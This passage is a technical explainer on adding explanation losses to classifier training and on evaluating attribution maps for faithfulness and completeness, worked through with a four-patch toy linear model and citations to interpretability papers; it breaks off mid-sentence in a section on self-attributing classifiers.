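# Training classifiers with explanation losses: completeness, separation, sharpness and their cost in accuracy

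## How an explanation loss is added to a classifier's training

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. People usually train one only to get the label right. An attribution map scores each input feature (a pixel, a patch, a word) by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. An explanation loss adds a second training criterion by penalizing maps that lack some wanted property. The hope is that a classifier trained this way will have maps that show more about how it arrives at its labels, but a lower penalty does not by itself show that they do.

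For each class the classifier produces a logit, a real-valued score. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. It is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ falls towards 0. Training changes the classifier's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples.

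The example in this and later sections is an image with four patches, each of brightness 1, so $x = (1,1,1,1)$. There are two classes, A and B, and the correct label is A. The model is linear. Each class has one weight per patch, and its logit is the sum of each weight times that patch's brightness. The weights are (2,1,1,0) for A and (2,0,0,1) for B, so the logits are 4 and 3. The softmax gives $p(A) = 0.731$, and the cross-entropy is 0.313.

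In this model, the attributions are easy to read off. Patch 1 adds 2 to A's logit, patches 2 and 3 add 1 each, and patch 4 adds nothing. Attributions are less obvious in deep networks, and there are dozens of methods for computing them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define an attribution as a vector that distributes credit for a prediction, typically one class's logit, among the input features. They argue that every method of computing this vector rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. A loss on the attribution map therefore depends on the same assumptions.

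### Computing the map

The simplest map is the input gradient, the derivative of a class's output with respect to each input feature. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe it as a first-order account of the model's behaviour near one input, with large values at features that would move the output if they changed. The map depends on which output one differentiates. In the toy model, the gradient of A's logit is (2,1,1,0), while the gradient of the probability $p(A)$ is (0, 0.197, 0.197, −0.197). Patch 1 has a value of zero in the second map because brightening it raises both logits equally. Probability gradients can also be close to zero far from the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie, so a small value there doesn't necessarily mean the feature is unimportant.

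Gradient times input multiplies each component of the gradient by the feature's own value. On the toy image the two maps are the same because every patch has the value 1. If patch 3 were black (value 0), its gradient for A would still be 1 but the product would be 0, because the patch contributes nothing even though the model is sensitive to it. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such networks are linear in small regions of the input space. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* that, for these networks, the product gives each pixel's linear contribution to the output.

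Grad-CAM works on an internal layer, usually the last convolutional one. That layer outputs a stack of grids, or channels, each with large values where some learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class output with respect to each channel $U_c$, averages it over all positions to get one weight $\alpha_c$, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

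$$\text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_c U_c\Big)$$

The map has the resolution of the internal layer, which is much coarser than the image. The last operation discards any region whose total counts against the class.

A learned mask comes from a trained component that outputs a value between 0 and 1 for every location. Training multiplies the image by the mask, runs the classifier on the result, and adjusts the component so that the classifier still predicts the class. Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2025), in *P-TAME*, point out that cross-entropy on the masked image has a trivial solution, a mask of all ones, which leaves the image unchanged. They therefore add a penalty on the mask's area and another on its variation between neighbouring positions. Masks can conflict with gradients even in the toy model. Keeping only patches 2 and 3 gives logits of 2 and 0 and raises $p(A)$ to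 0.881, so a mask trained with an area penalty would leave out patch 1, even though that patch contributes most to A's logit.

### The combined objective

Now take a second linear model with the same logits on the same image.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, class A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| First model, class B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second model, class A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
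| Second model, class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Both models give $p(A) = 0.731$ and a cross-entropy of 0.313, so cross-entropy on this image provides no reason to move from one to the other. (They do behave differently when a patch is missing, which matters for accuracy.)

Large networks leave the same freedom. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a task objective generally has many minimisers, which reach the same loss while relying on different concepts, and they use an extra requirement to select among them. Years earlier, Ross and colleagues had demonstrated this on a small scale with 5 by 5 pixel images in which two rules separated the classes equally well: whether the four corners shared a colour, and whether the three top-middle pixels all differed. Ordinary training led to the corner rule from every random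 start. When they penalised gradients at the corners, the network learned the other rule.

The usual way to impose such a requirement is to add it to the loss:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \cdot L_{exp}$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, $L_{exp}$ is the explanation loss, and λ sets the weight of the explanation loss relative to the cross-entropy. A finite λ penalizes violations of the desired property but does not guarantee that the classifier will have it.

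For the toy models, let $L_{exp}$ be a crude measure of overlap, the sum of the patch-by-patch products of the maps for A and B. The first model scores 4, all of it from patch 1, and the second scores 0. With λ = 0.1, the total losses are 0.713 and 0.313, which breaks the tie in favour of the second model. The squared length of the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is 0.217 for the first model and 1.808 for the second, so using that quantity as the explanation loss instead would break the tie in favour of the first. Each result reflects the property chosen for the loss and doesn't show which model has the better reasons.

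Choosing λ is difficult when the aim is to stop a model from using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. The validation data may contain the same shortcut, in which case models that use it score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the explanation penalty and the cross-entropy are roughly equal, which in most of their experiments meant λ = 1000. Values ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but a far larger λ outweighed the cross-entropy so heavily that the network guessed at random. The value of 1000 depends on the scale of their penalty, so λ is not comparable between papers that use different penalties.

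### One training step

A step with a gradient-based map goes as follows:

1. Run the image forward through the network to get the logits and the cross-entropy.
2. Run backward from one class's logit to the input, or to an internal layer, to get the map.
3. Compute $L_{exp}$ from the map and add λ times the result to the cross-entropy.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little against that derivative.

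In the first toy model, consider only the two weights on patch 1, both equal to 2. Cross-entropy alone would raise A's weight by 0.269 and lower B's by 0.269 (times the learning rate, which sets the size of the step). The overlap penalty at λ = 0.1 pushes both weights down by 0.2. The net effect is that A's weight rises by 0.069 and B's falls by 0.469. At λ = 0.2, A's weight on patch 1 would fall as well, although a higher one would lower the cross-entropy. The two terms already compete for a single weight. (A usable overlap loss would take magnitudes or positive parts first, since products of signed scores can go below zero without limit.)

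Step 4 is harder in a deep network. The map $g = \partial z_A / \partial x$ is already a derivative, and to change it one must know how it responds to the weights θ:

$$\frac{\partial L_{exp}}{\partial \theta} = \left(\frac{\partial^2 z_A}{\partial x \, \partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L_{exp}}{\partial g}$$

The bracket contains second derivatives, one for every pair of an input feature and a weight. This matrix would be enormous for a real network, but it doesn't have to be written out. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, showed how to compute the exact product with a constant multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats the forward pass followed by the backward pass as one network of twice the depth and backpropagates through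 all of it.

Etmann also measures computation by the number of times a layer's linear map is applied, since these applications take up most of the time in typical networks. For a network of $L$ layers, an ordinary training step needs $2L-1$ applications. Adding a penalty on the gradient of the classification loss itself raises the total to $4L-1$, because the two terms share some intermediate values. Other gradient penalties generally raise it to $5L-2$. With 50 layers, the totals are 99, 199 and 248, so the explanation loss multiplies the computation by about 2 to 2.5. Penalising the explanation maps of many classes multiplies the extra computation. Rao and colleagues, whose images often contain several labelled objects, limit it by sampling one of the classes present in each image and penalising only that class's map.

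The penalty can train the weights of a ReLU network even though the second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere. For a single unit, $z = v \cdot \max(0, wx)$ with $wx$ positive, the input gradient is $vw$, which changes with both weights. Etmann shows that this holds in general for the weights of such networks, while the biases (the constants added at each layer) receive no gradient from a penalty on logit gradients. The penalty also jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, though averaging over a batch smooths the jumps enough for training to proceed.

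An explanation loss requires an attribution map that can be differentiated, so Rao and colleagues leave out attribution methods whose maps can't be. A learned mask comes out of a forward pass, so training with it needs only first derivatives, but the classifier has to run a second time on the masked image.

### From double backpropagation to human annotations

The extra backward pass predates the interest in explanations. *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1991) introduced double backpropagation, which adds to the normal loss a term that depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Drucker and Le Cun wanted small changes in the input to cause small changes in the output, so that a network would do better on characters outside its training set. Flake and Pearlmutter write the added term as $\|\partial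 E/\partial x\|^2$, where $E$ is the error. This quantity was 0.217 and 1.808 for the toy models.

Ross and colleagues credit this work and turn the penalty into a constraint on explanations. An annotator supplies a mask $M$ with $M_{nd} = 1$ wherever feature $d$ ought to be irrelevant to example $n$, and training minimises the cross-entropy plus

$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_d \Big( M_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk} \Big)^2$$

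together with an ordinary penalty on large weights. They shrink gradients in irrelevant places and do not try to enlarge them in relevant ones, since nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. Their best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey swatch in one corner. The shade of the swatch gives away the digit in training and is random in the test. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. With the swatches marked as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level the same network reaches on digits without swatches, about 96%. This is stronger evidence than a tidier map would be, because the test changes the data and looks at what the network does.

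Many annotation-based losses followed. Rao and colleagues used photographs of everyday scenes and replaced exact object outlines with bounding boxes, which are easier to draw. They found guidance effective with boxes on as little as 1% of the training images. Callanan, Garcia-Cabrera and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating feature attribution methods into the loss function of deep learning classifiers*, trained classifiers on synthesised cardiac MRI scans with a loss they call a heatmap loss. The classifiers were as accurate as those trained ordinarily, and more of the heatmap fell within the heart. For text, annotators mark words. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes this as expensive and extracts the target scores from large language models instead.

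A map that agrees with an annotation is plausible, meaning that it matches what people think the evidence should be, but it may still misreport what the classifier uses. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) includes a human prior in the combined objective and acknowledges this problem by treating the prior as weak and possibly incomplete guidance. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured the gap by pasting items of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and planting several kinds of shortcut: a coloured square, a telltale background, and a colour cast over the whole image. Losses on the map raised agreement with the object's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on altered images, for instance with everything but the object removed, improved it by up to 4.8 points. The comparison chose λ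 by accuracy on the same test images, in which the shortcut no longer worked, so even the 1.6-point gain is probably overstated.

### Losses on a property of the map, and explainers for a fixed classifier

The losses in the following sections use no annotations. They only encourage the map to account for all the evidence, the maps for different classes to overlap little, or the scores to concentrate on few features. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) also distinguishes human-annotated from annotation-free methods, and warns that annotation-free methods may settle on meaningless regions. Double backpropagation is also annotation-free. It is close to the loss in *Right for the Right Reasons* with a mask of all ones, which penalizes the gradients for every feature.

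Training without annotators saves money but loses the information they would provide about which features the classifier should use. The overlap penalty is zero for the second toy model whatever patch 1 contains. If patch 1 held a watermark that happens to accompany class A in the training images, training would have moved A's evidence onto the watermark, and the penalty would still be zero. Ross and colleagues partly solve this by training a network, marking the features with the largest gradients as forbidden, training another network with a penalty for relying on them, and repeating. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the baseline accuracy. A person must still inspect the resulting networks and decide which one relies on the right features.

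Some papers use very similar penalties to train a separate explainer for an existing classifier. In *P-TAME*, Ntrougkas and colleagues keep the classifier's weights fixed, take image features from a second fixed network, and train only the component that turns those features into masks. The area penalty looks just like a sharpness loss, but it cannot change the classifier's accuracy or the evidence it uses. When a paper reports a smaller or cleaner map after training, readers therefore need to check which weights were trained. If only the explainer's were, the classifier has not changed. If the classifier's were trained too, the difference in the map could come from either, and the map alone does not show which.

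## What it means for an attribution map to be faithful

An attribution map is faithful if it ranks features by their real effect on the classifier's output. Testing this requires changing the input and observing how the output changes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness more broadly, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. It distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and considers it dangerous to confuse the two. When an explanation has legal consequences, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome.

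Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore break faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity, that one can check. They start from a set of interventions, such as hiding one word of a text, and a tolerance ξ. Agreement holds if the attribution scores predict the effect of every intervention in the set to within that tolerance:

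$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the logit, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change that the scores imply without running the model again. Validity holds if training prepared the model for inputs altered in this way. The language model Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so it is prepared for text with a word hidden, whereas most image classifiers were never trained on images with a blacked-out square.

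The first toy model shows that a map can satisfy agreement without satisfying validity. Its map for class A, (2,1,1,0), gives the exact fall in A's logit when any one patch turns black, so agreement holds with ξ = 0. But if no training image contained a black patch, validity fails, and the map doesn't meet the definition.

### A faithful map that looks wrong

Localisation is the extent to which a map falls inside an annotated region, such as an object or a tumour. The pointing game score is the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the region. Relevance mass is the fraction of the total attribution inside the region. Both are easy to compute from the annotations, and neither involves running the classifier on a changed image. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes localisation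 and faithfulness from stability, which it calls transformation consistency and which means, for example, that the map flips when the image flips.

Suppose the object in the toy image fills patches 2 and 3, and patch 1 is a corner with a watermark. The second toy model's map for A is (4,0,0,0), which gets the lowest possible scores, a miss in the pointing game and a relevance mass of 0. But the map is right that the model relies on the corner, because blacking out the corner lowers $p(A)$ from 0.731 to 0.047. A map of (0,2,2,0) would score a hit and a relevance mass of 1, even though blacking out patches 2 and 3 leaves $p(A)$ at 0.731. A stability test wouldn't catch this false map either, because a map that always follows the object flips with the image as reliably as one that always follows the watermark.

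Decoy MNIST is an example of this with trained networks. The ordinary network relied on the grey swatch, so a faithful map must highlight a corner that any annotator would exclude. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make the same point about a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. Scoring its map against a box around the car would penalise the map for correctly highlighting the road.

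Akter and colleagues trained a classifier on a set of brain MRI scans. Earlier research had found that one can predict the type of tumour in these scans without looking at the tumour, for instance from the anatomy visible in the selected slice. Trained with cross-entropy alone, the classifier correctly identified about 95% of pituitary tumours, but the peak of its Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour in only about 7% of cases. Either the classifier used the surroundings or Grad-CAM misplaced the evidence. Localisation scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and Akter and colleagues don't claim to know which is correct.

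### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion scores so that evaluation would not depend on human annotations. The deletion score comes from the following procedure:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution for one class.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, such as black.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the probability of the class.
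4. Continue down the ranking until no pixels are left.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is better, because removing the most important pixels first should lower the class probability quickly. The insertion score starts with a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Recent papers often combine the two. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area.

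The first toy model gives a surprising result on this test. The table compares removing patches in the order given by its map of A's logit, (2,1,1,0), with removing them in the order given by the gradient of $p(A)$, (0, 0.197, 0.197, −0.197). Removed patches turn black, and when patches tie, the lower-numbered one is removed first.

| Number of patches removed | $p(A)$, order 1, 2, 3, 4 (logit map) | $p(A)$, order 2, 3, 1, 4 (probability map) |
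|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Area under the curve | 0.529 | 0.413 |

The logit map ranks patch 1 first, but removing that patch leaves $p(A)$ at 0.731. Removing patches 2 and 3 lowers $p(A)$ to 0.269. The probability map also does better on insertion from a black image, scoring 0.777 against the logit map's 0.682.

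The logit map is still exact for A's logit, but patch 1 raises both logits equally and so doesn't affect the probability. If the test recorded A's logit instead of its probability, the areas would be 1.25 for the logit map's order and 1.75 for the other, and the logit map would score better. A deletion score therefore depends on both the map and the choice of output, and a poor score may only mean that the map explains one output while the test measures another.

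The deletion and insertion scores are also biased toward opposite map shapes. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps gave better deletion scores and more spread-out maps gave better insertion scores. The paper attributes the insertion result to spread-out maps restoring more of the secondary evidence early on. It prefers deletion, which starts from the real image, to insertion, which starts from an arbitrary blank one. When a classifier is trained with a sharpness loss, however, a better deletion score alone could reflect only a change in the maps' shape.

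Deletion and insertion are also limited because they use only the order of the features. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) separates such measures from those that correlate the size of the scores with the size of the effects. On the first toy model, maps of (2,1,1,0) and (20,1,1,0) have identical deletion curves, although patch 1 receives 50% of the attribution in the first and 91% in the second. The second map overstates patch 1's effect on the logit tenfold, and no test based only on order would detect the error.

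A good score covers only part of what people mean by a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion area shows that the retained pixels are enough to produce the output along one sequence of altered images. It doesn't show that the network computes that output the same way it does on the intact image.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and removing whole regions

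Researchers who work with text usually report comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define them for a rationale $r$, a part of the input that supposedly supports the prediction. If $m(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the rationale and $m(r)$ is the probability when the model sees only the rationale. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the model needed the rationale. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means that the model lost little when everything else disappeared. In the first toy model, patch 1 alone has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.231. Patches 2 and 3 together have 0.462 and −0.150. The negative value arises because the removed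 patches include patch 4, which is evidence for B.

A map with a score for every feature doesn't pick out a single rationale. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, therefore average the drop over all $N$ steps of removal:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ features})\big]$$

Comprehensiveness tests remove features from the highest score down, and sufficiency tests remove them from the lowest score up. They closely resemble deletion and insertion, respectively. If the replacement value is the same, removing the lowest-ranked features first produces the same altered inputs as restoring the highest-ranked first, but in reverse order.

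Single pixels are poor units for such tests because a pixel's neighbours usually carry the same information. *IROF* (iterative removal of features; Rieger and Hansen, 2020) removes whole regions instead. It divides the image into segments of similar pixels, ranks the segments by mean attribution, and replaces them in that order, one at a time, with the mean colour of the dataset. At each step it divides the class probability by its value on the intact image. The score is the area above the resulting curve, and a larger area is better.

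IROF and deletion can disagree for good reason. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that a map can do well on deletion by identifying the few pixels that disturb a network most, without identifying the most important regions. A map can also get a decent IROF score without using the network at all. On a skin-disease classifier, Rieger and Hansen tested an edge detector that looked only at the image. It scored 30.3, against 25.7 for plain gradient maps and 29.2 for Integrated Gradients, a widely used method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the input. Edges in these photographs probably coincide with lesions, so a map can pick out useful regions without reflecting how the classifier works. Readers therefore need a baseline like this one to judge a study's IROF scores.

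### Altered inputs and retraining

All of these tests require a replacement for the removed feature, and the replacement affects the result. In the first toy model, blacking out patches 2 and 3 lowers $p(A)$ to 0.269, but replacing them with a mid-grey of brightness 0.5 lowers it only to 0.5. Rieger and Hansen tested whether IROF could distinguish gradient maps from random rankings on forty images. The p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the maps were no better than random, was 0.0000036 with the mean colour as the replacement and 0.12 with black. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. This makes the result less dependent on one choice, but all three replacements still produce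 images unfamiliar to the model.

Replacements can also introduce false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if an oval region is the first to appear on a plain canvas, a classifier may identify it as a balloon, so they use a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they use a constant colour, because good classifiers can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. When the probability falls, the curve doesn't show whether the classifier lost evidence or reacted to an unfamiliar kind of input. In the terms of Madsen and colleagues, these tests measure agreement without validity.

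Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) addresses the problem by testing networks on the same kind of altered images they were trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues compute a map for every image, replace the highest-ranked share of pixels with a constant, and train a new network from scratch on the altered dataset. They repeat the training five times for each attribution method and share of removed pixels. If the new networks are much less accurate, the removed pixels contained information that the others did not.

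The cost is enormous. Rieger and Hansen estimated that evaluating the methods in their comparison this way would take 241 days on eight GPUs. There are also three problems with the result:

- Redundant features can hide each other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on small photographs didn't drop for three attribution methods until 70% of the pixels had gone.
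- The removed area can itself give away the class. A hole in the shape of a bird still tells the new network that there was a bird.
- Blurry maps have an advantage, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023).

ROAR can show that a map marks informative pixels, but not that a classifier trained with an explanation loss relied on them. The final measurement is made on new networks, which may use different evidence from the original classifier.

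Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, stay much closer to the original network. They fine-tune it for 30 epochs on the usual images, with one randomly chosen patch replaced in half of them. The choice of patch depends on neither the map nor the class, so it can't leak information about the label. They then divide each test image into 16 patches, delete one at a time, record the drop in the logit, and compute the rank correlation between these drops and the attribution in each patch. A score of 1 means the map ranks the patches in the same order as the logit drops.

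In their experiments, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 76% of intact images correctly but only 42% when the most damaging patch was missing. Fine-tuning raised accuracy with the patch missing to 54%. Some of the original drop was therefore due to the unfamiliar blank square, although fine-tuning may also have taught the network to make better use of the remaining patches. Filling the patch with noise or blur instead of a constant, with matching fine-tuning, hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96).

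The results also suggest that faithful attribution maps are rare. The best general-purpose method scored only 0.25 on the ResNet-50, while BagNet-33, a network designed to be easier to explain, reached 0.797. However, these scores come from deleting single patches. If either of two patches is enough to identify the class, deleting one changes nothing, so both are scored as unimportant.

### Comparing differently trained classifiers

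Studies of explanation losses usually compare a classifier trained with the loss to one trained without it. This is harder than comparing two maps of the same classifier. The map of A's logit is exact for both toy models, and both start from $p(A) = 0.731$, but their deletion scores are 0.529 and 0.189. The second model has a better score because its evidence for A is all in one patch and that patch does nothing for B.

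The softmax is only partly responsible. Edin and colleagues construct two linear models whose output is a plain sum, with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). On an input of four ones, both output 1. Removing features in the correct order from the first model produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For the second, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. Comprehensiveness is therefore higher for the model that relies on fewer features, even when both maps are perfect. A sharpness loss is meant to produce such models, so it could raise the score without making the maps any more faithful.

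The highest possible comprehensiveness also depends on how a model combines features. When a model needs two features together, removing either one destroys the evidence at once, but when either is enough, the output holds until both are gone. In another pair of toy models from Edin and colleagues, which differ only in this respect, the highest possible comprehensiveness is 0.925 for the model that needs both features and 0.6 for the model that needs only one.

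Curves can also differ because one network is more confident than another. Doubling all the weights of the first toy model changes neither its labels nor the ranking of its patches, but when patches 2 and 3 go black, $p(A)$ now falls from 0.881 to 0.119 instead of from 0.731 to 0.269. Rieger and Hansen argue that dividing by the starting probability makes networks comparable. This corrects for a curve's starting height, but the original toy models already start at the same height, so the division doesn't remove the gap between them.

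Edin and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the features could achieve on a given model and input, and rescale:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The limits varied widely between real language models on the same short reviews. The upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model but often changed the ranking of models. On a set of news articles, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness scores before and after rescaling was 0.90 for attribution methods and 0.25 for models. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading venues that compared scores across models without rescaling, including several on training models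 to be more interpretable. They recommend rescaling even when two models differ only in their random starting weights.

Checking every ordering for rescaling is possible only for the shortest inputs, and an approximate search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. The rescaled score also still depends on which output is measured. Rescaling the toy models' deletion curves gives 0.68 for the first model and 1 for the second, although both maps are exact for the logit.

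The single-patch score of Hesse and colleagues does not depend on how confident the classifier is, because doubling the logits doubles every drop and leaves the ranks unchanged. But it requires fine-tuning both classifiers, and fine-tuning with cross-entropy alone may undo part of what the explanation loss achieved. A careful comparison would therefore keep the explanation loss during fine-tuning or check that the maps have not changed.

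## Completeness: accounting for all the evidence

Research on attribution maps uses the word "completeness" in at least three senses, and a map can be complete in one but far from complete in another. In the sum sense, a map is complete if its scores add up to the classifier's output, or to the difference between that output and the output for a baseline input. In the coverage sense, a map is complete if the highlighted part of the image contains all the evidence for the class, leaving none in the rest. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, use the word in a weaker sense than coverage, in which the highlighted part only has to be enough to produce the label.

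### Attributions that add up to the output

The best-known statement of the sum sense comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

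The completeness axiom is then

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness holds for Integrated Gradients because adding up the slope of a function along a path gives the total change in the function. In the first toy model, $p(A)$ is 0.5 for a black image and 0.731 for the real one. Integrated Gradients for $p(A)$ are (0, 0.231, 0.231, −0.231), which add up to the difference of 0.231. Gradient times input gives (0, 0.197, 0.197, −0.197), which adds up to 0.197 because it uses only the slope at the end of the path.

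Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to rule out a worse error of the same kind. Suppose a function of one feature rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the feature no credit, although it is responsible for the whole output. Completeness prevents this error because if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the entire difference in output.

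Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, have the same property. Starting with every feature absent, one adds the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In any one order, the credits add up to the output with all features minus the output with none, so the averages do too. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) calls this property local accuracy, and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that cost-sharing researchers call it efficiency.

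Completeness constrains only a map's total, so any split with the right total satisfies it. In the first toy model, where A's logit is 4, the maps (2,1,1,0), (4,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,4) are all complete relative to a black baseline, even though the last gives all the credit to the one patch that has no effect on A's logit.

Well-motivated methods can also both be complete and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3). Integrated Gradients credit $x_1$ with 1 and $x_2$ with 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley values are ½ each, because whichever feature is changed last from its baseline value produces the whole change in output, and each feature is last in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers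 somewhat subjective.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, the Integrated Gradients for A's logit are (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and with a white baseline they are all zero, but both maps are complete. To compute Shapley values, one must replace absent features, either with values drawn independently of the visible features or with values consistent with them. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent of one another.

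Completeness therefore determines a unique method only when combined with other requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) mentions counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients is the unique solution, and uses other sets of axioms to establish uniqueness. One set consists of completeness, linearity, zero credit for features the model ignores, and a condition on how attributions change for features that play symmetric roles.

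Adding axioms can also make attribution methods less useful for learning how the model behaves near the input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley method SHAP. Linear here roughly means that when features don't interact, each one's attribution depends only on its own part of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such a method cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all.

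In a model with one feature, a complete attribution equals the change in output from the baseline, which may have little relation to the slope at the input. For example, let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare $f(x) = x$ with $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both go from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

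The theorem covers the worst case over a large class of models, so a particular trained network might behave better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets. They advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model many times, which is close to what the deletion tests in the previous section do.

Completeness in the sum sense is a poor candidate for an explanation loss. The loss could penalise the squared gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the output. If the attributions are Integrated Gradients, this gap is zero whatever the network's weights, so the penalty has zero gradient and does not affect training. If a trained component produces the map, the penalty has an effect, but it imposes only one constraint on a map that may have hundreds of scores.

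### A classifier that sums its own attributions

A model can instead satisfy the sum property by construction, if it computes the attributions first and obtains its output by adding them up. Naouar, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *One For All*, train a medical image classifier of this kind. It divides an image into 196 patches and outputs two numbers for each patch $i$ and each class: $\phi_i^+$ for the patch's contribution when it is visible, and $\phi_i^-$ for its contribution when it is hidden. The attribution is the difference, and the prediction is

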